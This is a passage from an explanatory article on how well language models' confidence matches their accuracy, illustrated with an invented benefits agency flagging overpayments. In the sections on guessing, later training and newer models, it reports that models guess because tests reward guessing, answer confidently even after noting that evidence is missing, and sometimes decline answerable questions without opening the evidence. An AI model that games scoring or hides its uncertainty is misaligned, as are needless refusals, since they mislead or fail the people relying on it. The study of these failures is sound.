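| 60% | 0.60 | –0.60 | –3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | –1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, even a 30% guess is worth making. With a penalty of 9, an 80% answer isn't.

The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Errors fell in all four models, but so did the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

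### Doubts about the guessing argument

The algebra is hard to dispute, but it shows only that guessing raises a score. Finding out how much of the guessing in actual models comes from developers pursuing such scores would take empirical evidence. Training on human ratings is at least one other cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing the public tests would not change that preference.

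A penalty also doesn't help when the model's probability is wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, observe that the scoring rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model estimates its chances correctly. For the agency's 300 flags with incomplete records, the stated confidence is 90%. With a penalty of 3, each flag has an expected score of 0.9 – 0.3 = 0.6, so the model should go ahead. But only 30% of those flags are right, so the true average is –1.8, and the rule would let through all 210 false accusations.

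Not every false answer is a guess. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and Terven and colleagues point out that methods that check whether answers agree can miss such consistent errors. Asking twice would have exposed the three different birthdays, but it wouldn't expose an outdated income limit that appears on thousands of web pages.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors on a question as equally bad, although the harm varies with the use, and that it reduces the many ways of expressing doubt to "I don't know". Letting the model search for information helps, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

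There is also some disagreement over whether false statements are inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says they aren't, because a model can abstain. That is true in principle, since a program that answered from a fixed list of checked facts and otherwise declined would never make anything up, but few people would find it useful. The practical question is how many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid false ones.

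The argument applies less directly to the agency's own scoring model. Training based on the logarithm of the probability penalizes confident errors heavily, so the model gets the best expected score when its probabilities match the actual frequencies in cases like those in the training data. The model's problem is missing facts, which no scoring rule can supply.

### What later training does to confidence

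*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but also more overconfident. The paper recommended temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number before softmax converts them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that gives the best calibration on cases kept out of training.

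*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) still uses the method, and needed a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. Dividing outputs of 4 and 0 by 4.1 lowers the leading probability from 98% to 73%. But the method divides every case's outputs by the same number, so, like reporting 60% for all 600 flags, it can't separate the agency's complete records from its incomplete ones.

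How well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy depends a good deal on the stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that earlier studies found pretrained models generally give well-calibrated probabilities for the next word, and that later training significantly damages this calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

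Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, which can inflate the model's confidence. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a model that always picks A is right in 60%. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, training pushes the probability of picking A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

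*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this kind of sharpening in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, after reinforcement learning and after a related method that trains on preferred answers. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but mainly because accuracy rose. Further training on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) restored good calibration, so the damage can be repaired, at least in a model of this size.

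Later training doesn't always make confidence less useful, either. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first copied correct solutions written by a larger model. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. The third wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied a target for each word, a method called on-policy distillation.

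Li and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next words. Before the model began to reason, they checked how often confidence was higher on a problem it would solve than on one it wouldn't, where chance gives 0.5. Afterwards, they took many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

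| Version | Ranking of problems before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was on average more confident at the start about problems it got wrong than about those it got right. Yet its confidence in finished solutions was the most useful of the four. An organisation that used the initial confidence figure to decide which difficult cases to send to staff would have sent the wrong ones.

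These results concern one small model and mathematics problems with definite answers. They also show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A model could rank its answers perfectly and still report 99% confidence where 80% would be accurate. But the results suggest that an agency shouldn't carry over its trust in a model's confidence after the supplier retrains it.

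How a user measures the model's confidence also matters. The user can take it from the probability of the answer's words or from a percentage that the model writes out, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites studies that found over- and underconfidence in such measures. The section "Testing a model's confidence before relying on it" covers how to measure over- and underconfidence when someone deliberately withholds information.

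### A usable signal inside the model

Even a model that guesses may contain information about how likely it is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether this information affects a model's decision to abstain. They converted SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and ran the experiment in four stages.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. It got 63.7% right, and the researchers recorded its confidence in each answer after temperature scaling. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%.

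GPT-4o's confidence in the first stage predicted which questions it would decline to answer in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside text. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

Prediction doesn't establish cause, so in the third stage the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They took the difference between its activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of these at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift of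 confidence between the real options and abstention, which is good evidence that the confidence signal drives abstention.

In the fourth stage, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be before answering. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but they didn't apply it as stated. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even though the required confidence was about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers reworded it. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained on just 4% of questions in the second stage. So a caseworker who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can't assume the model will apply that threshold.

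The signal is also rather imprecise. When GPT-4o could abstain, the share of questions it answered wrongly fell by 22.9 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly fell by 33.7 points. Gemma's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, scoring 0.59 where chance is 0.5. A model can use its confidence consistently and still be wrong. Because every question had a correct answer among its options, the experiment can't show what happens when a fact needed to decide the answer is missing.

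### Training a model to abstain

If the signal exists, developers might train a model to use it better. Terven and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from TriviaQA. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised errors according to a threshold stated in the question. The other left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide whether to show each answer. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

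The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Stating the threshold in the prompt worked badly: the untrained model answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. A better baseline had the original model judge whether its own answer was true, then calibrated the resulting probability. It answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of its answers wrong. The selector answered more questions, 30.9%, and got only 14.5% of its answers wrong.

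The reinforcement learning was inconclusive. Terven and colleagues ran four versions three times each, and the differences between versions changed direction from run to run. They identify one difficulty with the reward. The training compares several responses to the same question, and with a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one –0.85. With a threshold of 0.65, the scores are 0.35 and –0.65. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the model learns nothing from the penalty unless at least one response in the group is an abstention. They don't claim that this explains their results, and other training set-ups may do better.

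Automatic marking added some noise because it counted an answer as wrong if its wording didn't match the reference list. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked as errors were correct. The selector still had an advantage on TriviaQA after these corrections.

It didn't carry over fully to a second collection, NQ-Open, whose questions weren't used for training or calibration. The selector still beat the baseline on average, but its overall score was below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. At the threshold of 0.85, at least 85% of the answers it showed should have been right, but only about 66% were. An agency that trained a selector on claims from people with monthly salaries could have the same problem when fruit pickers first applied.

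## Testing a model's confidence before relying on it

An organisation can test a model's confidence without seeing its weights or its training data. The test has four steps:

1. Collect cases whose true outcomes the organisation knows.
2. Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on those cases.
3. Repeat the comparison for cases with incomplete records.
4. Delete facts from complete records and see whether confidence falls.

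The effect of missing facts shows up mainly in steps 3 and 4, so the single number from step 2 is not enough to measure it.

### Cases with known outcomes

The test cases should be recent ones the developers did not use in training, because a model usually does better on cases it has learned from. For the invented agency, "settled as overpaid" is a poor outcome to test against, since it records only what an investigator decided. The agency would do better to take a random sample of claims, including some the model did not flag, and ask employers and claimants for payslips.

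Even published tests contain wrong answers. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found 22 biology test questions that the supplied data could settle, then dropped four because the data did not support the official answer.

The sample also has to be big enough. If a model is right on 30% of 300 claims, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. With 20 claims, it is about 20 points. An agency that has few claims from fruit pickers will have to look for them deliberately.

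### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of step 2 is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the conclusions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. In each bin she takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy and ignores its sign. She then averages the differences, giving more weight to bins with more conclusions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b – confidence_b|

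Here n_b is the number of conclusions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 100 conclusions and gets 85 right, and assigns 65% confidence to another 100 and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

Because ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the tester should report average confidence and accuracy as well. Small bins also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten conclusions 50% confidence, accuracy in that bin will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average, just by chance.

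The model reports 90% confidence on all 600 of the agency's flags, so they fall into one bin and the sum has only one term. The table gives the ECE for the current model and for a version that reports 60% on every flag.

| Employer records | Flags | Accuracy | ECE at 90% confidence | ECE at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300 | 90% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Incomplete | 300 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
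| All | 600 | 60% | 0.30 | 0 |

Developers could easily produce the 60% version by applying temperature scaling to all 600 claims together. The overall ECE would drop from 0.30 to 0 even though both groups would still be miscalibrated, because their opposite errors cancel inside the shared bin.

A buyer should ask for the expected calibration error (ECE) of each group separately, starting with complete and incomplete records, then the kinds of people whose records have the most gaps. It helps to choose the groups before looking at the results, since one or two groups out of twenty may look bad by chance.

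### Deleting facts on purpose

Step 3 works only for gaps the testers can already identify. In step 4 they create the gaps, so they know what is missing and what the true answer is.

Suppose the agency takes 200 settled claims with complete records, and the model gets 180 of them right with an average confidence of 90%. The testers then delete every leaving date and run the model again. This time it gets 110 right, or 55%. Its average confidence should fall just as far, to about 55%. If it stays at 88%, the model is overconfident by 33 percentage points, and even a fall to 75% would leave it overconfident by 20.

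Testers should delete facts the way the real system loses them. If the agency's program carries forward the old wage when a report is late, the test records should also show the old wage, because a blank field would be an easier test.

People who know the work need to choose which facts to withhold. For *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians ranked the clues in 40 medical cases by how much each supported the diagnosis or ruled out the alternatives. They wrote five versions of each case, from the full account to one without most of the important clues, while keeping the text readable. Caseworkers could rank the facts in a benefit claim the same way.

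Tests that delete information crudely can make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, then checked 33 of the shortened messages. Fourteen could still be answered safely, and seven asked for something like rewriting a text, where doubt about a diagnosis was irrelevant. Afrasyab also removed the patient's description from short exam questions. All four models appeared to fail between 86% and 92% of the time, but answering was not a failure because those questions made sense without the description.

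A deleted fact can also remain elsewhere in the file. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, a model detected one of their edits from a file name left inside a compressed file. An agency that deletes a leaving date must also delete the caseworker's note that mentions it.

Finally, the test needs a control. The agency could delete the claimant's telephone number, which should not affect the answer, and run some records twice to see how much the answers vary when the data stays the same. When Zhang and Li shuffled and renamed their data without altering the evidence, Anthropic's Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, which was also the rate for repeat runs on unchanged data.

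Some systems also list missing information. TrialGPT 2.0, which suggests clinical trials for patients, does this beside each suggestion (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*). Testers of such a system can check whether the deleted fact appears on the list.

When a fixed formula produces the conclusion, testers can calculate how the model should respond to a deleted input. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a design for clinical risk scores in which ordinary code calculates every score possible given the unknown inputs. If all of those scores put the patient in the same category, the missing inputs don't matter. Otherwise, the program prompts the clinician for the inputs that could change the category.

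### Medical questions with the right answer removed

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. For each question, the model had to choose one of four options and state its confidence.

The researchers first added warnings to the questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. The strongest warning left average confidence almost unchanged, at 80% for GPT-5, compared with 81% without a warning, and 90% for GPT-4o, compared with 91%. Accuracy hardly changed either, because the warnings were untrue and the questions still contained all their original details. A model that became much less confident would therefore have been less well calibrated, so Tahermazandarani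 and colleagues are too harsh in treating the results as a failure to register uncertainty.

In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted choosing it as abstention. The table compares the results with those for the original questions. Confident errors are wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence, shown as a share of all 500 questions.

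| Model | Original: accuracy | Original: confidence | Original: confident errors | Altered: abstained | Altered: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

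GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but it abstained on only 19% of the altered ones, less than the 25% expected from choosing among the four options at random. Its confidence fell to 69%, so it made fewer confident errors than the other models. But someone who had seen only its results on the original questions would have expected it to do far better.

The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of missing information, because it removed the correct option but left in all the clinical facts needed to work out the answer. A model that worked out the answer and didn't find it listed would be right to think that the information was sufficient and the options were wrong. This may explain some of the low abstention rates.

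A few entries also conflict with the paper's own formulas. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but on the original questions GPT-4o's ECE is 0.119 and the difference is 0.125. For LLaMA-3, the paper reports confident errors at 82.8% but all errors at only 79.8%. These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between models, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Also, none of the five models is among the newest.

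### Newer models

Afrasyab ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 200 questions from the same collection of Indian exams, with the right answer removed, these four models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 84% for the five older models. The conditions were easier for the newer models, so their lower rates may not reflect progress. The replacement option read "None of the other answers is correct", which was true, and the models' instructions stated that such an option might be right.

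Afrasyab also removed the patient's description from 100 American medical licensing questions and offered "not enough information" as an option. The models still picked a medical answer in 10% (Grok) to 20% (Opus) of cases. The conversations with half the last message missing did not include an option to abstain. AI models from other companies judged that Opus still gave a confident answer in 8% of these conversations, Grok in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini in 33%.

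Those figures depend on the judge. When GPT-5.5 marked its own answers, its rate was 14% instead of 30%. In a sample of 50 answers, the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. An organisation that uses a model to mark a deletion test should have people mark some of the answers too.

A model may notice that evidence is missing and answer anyway. Zhang and Li gave models data files about human cells, and in one run they had deleted the gene that identified a cell type. The model reported that the gene, PECAM1, was missing from the data, then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". Across the Claude models, including Opus 5.5, the model said that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of runs with the evidence removed. In 84% of those runs, it still gave the original answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6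 Sol reported the problem in 31% of runs.

The Claude models could answer 83% of the questions correctly without any data, so their prior knowledge often favoured the original answer. In a further test, Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer. On ten questions about genes, the models followed the new evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. This suggests that prior knowledge probably competed with the evidence. A benefits model that has learned that an undeclared wage usually means overpayment might likewise give too little weight to a leaving letter.

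After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, offering "the data are insufficient" as an answer more than halved the credit that models got for sticking to the original answer. It did not reduce accuracy on intact data. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't solve the problem on its own. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked what a cited case had decided. For 1,670 questions, the right answer was missing, but models could choose "none of the listed". Text-writing models still chose a wrong answer between 38% of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (the much older GPT-4o-mini).

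### Declining too often

A model that always abstains never makes a confident error, so a deletion test must also include questions the model can answer. In Demir's study, the most cautious model was Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong answer on 30% of the questions with no correct option, but it also declined 26% of the questions that had one. The text-writing models declined fewer than 8% of the questions with a correct option.

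OpenAI's late-2026 models sometimes abstain from questions that can be answered. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about changes in land, using satellite images. On 12 questions that the evidence could not settle, asked three times each, ten models correctly abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs. But on questions about recognising what an image shows, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%, mostly without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered many of the declined questions correctly.

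*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which uses a simulated crime investigation, found that declining to answer could be either prudent or too cautious. The GPT-6 models declined to name anyone in shootings where every model that answered lost marks, but Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined to identify a home that most models identified. Each model tried each kind of task only once, so chance may explain small differences.

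Some evidence suggests that models' confidence has come closer to their accuracy over time, at least at one company. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match pieces of writing to their authors. GPT-4o was right 25% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol, about two years newer, was right 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 64%, and abstained in 15 sessions. DeepSeek V4, also recent, never abstained and was among the most confident. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a test of 17 leading models in which the best scored only 59.5%. The researchers who ran that test concluded that the ability to abstain is largely separate from the ability to do the task. A buyer therefore can't infer one from the other.

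### Declining and calibration

A model can be good at declining to answer but poor at judging the answers it does give. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured what they call epistemic honesty with 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and documents with one detail blacked out. They analysed 14 models, all with extended reasoning switched off.

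The table shows three of them. Restraint is the share of questions a model declined or hedged on, and ECE covers only the answers it gave without hedging.

| Model | Restraint | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 0.37 |

Haiku declined most often, but when it did answer, its confidence was much less useful than Sonnet's. Şenol and colleagues had good reason to leave abstentions out of the ECE. They had told the models to report a confidence of 0 after declining, but the share of abstentions that did so ranged from 7% to 80%. Some models apparently reported how sure they were about declining. Including those figures would mix confidence in the decision to decline with confidence in an answer.

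As a deletion test, the researchers reran 259 of the questions about blacked-out documents with the missing detail restored. Models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the detail was missing, and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there. They did both in 95.8% of the pairs, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

This is much better than the results on cells and court cases, probably because a visible mark showed where the detail had been and the question asked for exactly that detail. The claimant's record in the benefits example has no such mark, only an old wage that looks current. Success with documents also didn't carry over to other kinds of question. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the 14 models on blacked-out documents and tenth on invented people and places.

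The absolute scores call for some caution because a program classified the answers by fixed rules. When people classified 560 of them, they found about 14 percentage points more restraint than the program did. The ranking changed less, and the same four Claude models stayed at the top.

### Telling a model how sure to be

Kumaran and colleagues found that telling a model how sure it must be before answering doesn't make it apply that threshold exactly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a scoring scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues to test whether the stated threshold makes any difference. The main experiment tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions.

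With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did, so a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that the models were properly cautious. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, if it changed it at all, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

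Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. In Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

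It is safer to recalibrate the model's confidence on cases with known outcomes and have ordinary software apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, Moon's models answered 46% of the questions this way and got 71% of those right, whereas with the "I abstain" line they answered only 7%. However, when Moon recalibrated on one collection of questions and tested on another that was harder for the models, this method did worse at a 75% threshold than never answering. The agency would therefore have to recalibrate on its own claims.

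### What a passed test leaves open

Facts that testers delete may differ from facts that go missing by themselves. Suppose half the claimants in the agency's complete records had left their jobs, compared with four out of five claimants whose dates are really missing. As in the earlier example, the right probability of overpayment without the date is 50% for the first group and 26% for the second. A model that reports 50% for both groups would pass the deletion test but be overconfident by 24 points on the second. Only step 3, which checks real incomplete records by telephoning each employer, would reveal this.

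Testers can also delete only the facts they know about. If no field records seasonal work and nobody at the agency thinks of it, a test on leaving dates won't show how the model handles fruit pickers.

A small test can find no errors even when the model makes them. If none of 60 deletions produces a confident error, the true rate could still be about 5%, because a model with that rate would make no confident errors in 60 cases about 5% of the time. Among 300 claims with the same gap, that rate would mean confident errors affecting about 15 people.

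## Choosing which cases a person must decide

The agency can act on a flagged claim by demanding repayment, drop the flag, or send the claim to a caseworker to decide. A caseworker's time is limited, so the agency needs a rule for choosing which claims she sees. The choice depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether she would notice the mistake.

### What acting, dropping and reviewing cost

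Suppose the agency assigns a cost of 10 to a wrongful debt, 5 to a missed overpayment and 0.5 to a review. The units are arbitrary, and counting a wrongful debt as twice as bad as a missed overpayment is a moral judgement. Suppose also that the caseworker has a catch rate of 90%, meaning that she rejects 90% of the wrong flags, and that she mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. (The next section, "Measuring whether a reviewer improves the decisions", covers how accurate real reviewers are.)

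Of the 300 flags with incomplete employer records, 70% are wrong. Acting on one therefore costs 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and dropping one costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A review costs 0.5 for the caseworker's time, plus the wrong flags she lets through and the right ones she rejects:

0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.35

The same sums for the complete records, where 10% of flags are wrong, give this table of average costs per flag:

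| Employer records | Act | Drop | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 4.50 | 1.05 |
| Incomplete | 7.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The cheapest plan is to act on the complete flags and review the incomplete ones. It compares with the alternatives as follows for all 600 flags.

| Plan | Reviews | Wrongful debts | Missed overpayments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all | 0 | 240 | 0 | 2,400 |
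| Drop all | 0 | 0 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Act on complete, drop incomplete | 0 | 30 | 90 | 750 |
| Review all | 600 | 24 | 36 | 720 |
| Act on complete, review incomplete | 300 | 51 | 9 | 705 |

The last two plans are nearly equal in cost, but reviewing everything prevents 27 more wrongful debts. If the agency raised the cost of a wrongful debt from 10 to 11, reviewing everything would become the cheapest plan. The best plan also depends on the cost of a review. Reviewing only the incomplete flags is best when a review costs between 0.45 and 0.65. Below that range the agency should review everything, and above it the agency should drop the incomplete flags. An agency should try several sets of costs before settling on a rule.

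The result also depends on the caseworker's catch rate. Below about 88%, dropping the incomplete flags costs less than having her review them. Her rate would probably be well below that if she could only reread the file, because the file shows the same out-of-date wage that caused the model's error. At 20%, a review would cost 6.25 per flag, almost as much as acting without one. The example's 90% catch rate assumes that she can ring the employer.

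### Chow's reject rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for declining to decide. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 – p, so the system should decline whenever 1 – p is greater than c. If c is 0.2, the system should answer only when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

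The agency has unequal costs and an imperfect reviewer, but the same reasoning works. If p is the probability that the agency overpaid, the three options cost:

- acting: 10 × (1 – p)
- dropping: 5 × p
- reviewing: 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 × (1 – p) + 0.1 × 5 × p = 1.5 – 0.5p

Dropping a case costs least when p is below about 27%, acting costs least when p is above about 89%, and the caseworker should get the cases in between. The true figures for the agency's two groups, 30% and 90%, are both close to a boundary, so small changes in the costs changed the best plan.

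A higher confidence threshold reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 95% confidence to 40 claims, 80% to 30 and 60% to another 30.

| Minimum confidence | Claims the model decides | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 80% | 70 | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 5% |

A correct probability already gives the chance of error, so filling in this table did not require checking the outcomes. Chow showed that, in general, the error rate can be calculated directly from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold.

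Chow's rule is convenient, but it relies on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

The agency's probabilities contain a very large error. All 600 flags have 90% confidence, which is above the 89% cut-off, so under the rule the agency acts on every one and sends none to a person. It would expect a total cost of 600 but incur 2,400. Raising the cut-off to 91% would send all 600 to the caseworker, and no cut-off would send her only the incomplete ones.

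Recalibrating the model to report 60% on every flag has the same effect as raising the cut-off, since 60% lies in the range for review. This is a decent result with these costs, because reviewing all 600 costs only 720. But an agency with 100,000 flags and a few dozen caseworkers couldn't review them all.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule penalizes every referral equally, as if a reviewer were equally good at all cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", which trains a model to take account of the person who will receive the case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a kind of melanoma without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But the model should decide them if the doctor is even worse at them, and it should hand over cases it handles fairly well if the doctor handles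 them better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where all errors are equally bad and referral itself is free. The system should defer when the expert's probability of being right, given what the model can see, is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. To learn this rule, their model has "defer" as an extra output beside the ordinary answers. For each training case, the developers need the record, the true outcome and the expert's own decision. Training then minimizes

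– log p(true answer) – m × log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. So training makes "defer" more likely on the kinds of case that the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with ideal training, minimizing this quantity leads to the best rule.

The method helps the agency because it learns from outcomes rather than relying on the model's stated confidence. The caseworker is right about 90% of flags whether the data is complete or incomplete, while the model is right about 90% of flags with complete data and 30% of those with incomplete data. Deferring to the caseworker therefore doesn't improve accuracy when the data is complete, but improves it by 60 percentage points when the data is incomplete.

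However, the model can learn this difference only if the database holds some sign that a report was missing. Otherwise the two groups look alike, and the model would learn only the averages, 60% for itself and 90% for the caseworker, and defer on all 600. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that an expert may have information the model lacks, and that it is hard to know when to defer without seeing that information.

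Madras and colleagues tested their method on real records with simulated decision-makers. One task was to predict whether American defendants would reoffend. The simulated person had a 24% error rate, compared with 29% for an ordinary model, because the researchers gave it data on whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. In another test, they made the simulated person unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The model learned to defer less often on those defendants, and the best combinations of model and simulated person were more accurate than either alone.

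These results show that the method can work when the person knows something decisive. But knowing about a later violent offence reveals the answer in some cases, and a caseworker's outside information is rarely that informative. A simulated person also doesn't get tired or start trusting the model too much.

An agency would need many claims with verified outcomes and a caseworker's independent decision on each. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, which would help when staff leave. Researchers have since extended the method to several experts, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes, so a system could in principle send fruit pickers' claims to someone who understands seasonal pay. The same paper points out that training formulas like Mozannar and Sontag's may fail to find a perfect division of work even when the kind of model being trained could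 represent one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, built so that the list contains the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose the agency wants the true answer on the list at least 80% of the time and has 99 claims with known outcomes that the developers didn't use in training. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each of the 99 claims, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
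2. It sorts the scores and takes the 80th lowest. Suppose this is 0.6.
3. For a new claim, it lists every answer whose score would be 0.6 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.4.

If the model gives 90% to "overpaid" and 10% to "not overpaid", the list contains only "overpaid", and the agency can act. If the model gives 55% and 45%, both answers are on the list, and the claim goes to the caseworker.

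The 80% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. If the new claim is the same sort of claim as the other 99, an assumption called exchangeability, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has an 80% chance of being among the 80 lowest. The assumption fails if, for example, the law changes after the agency collects its 99 claims, or fruit pickers start to apply.

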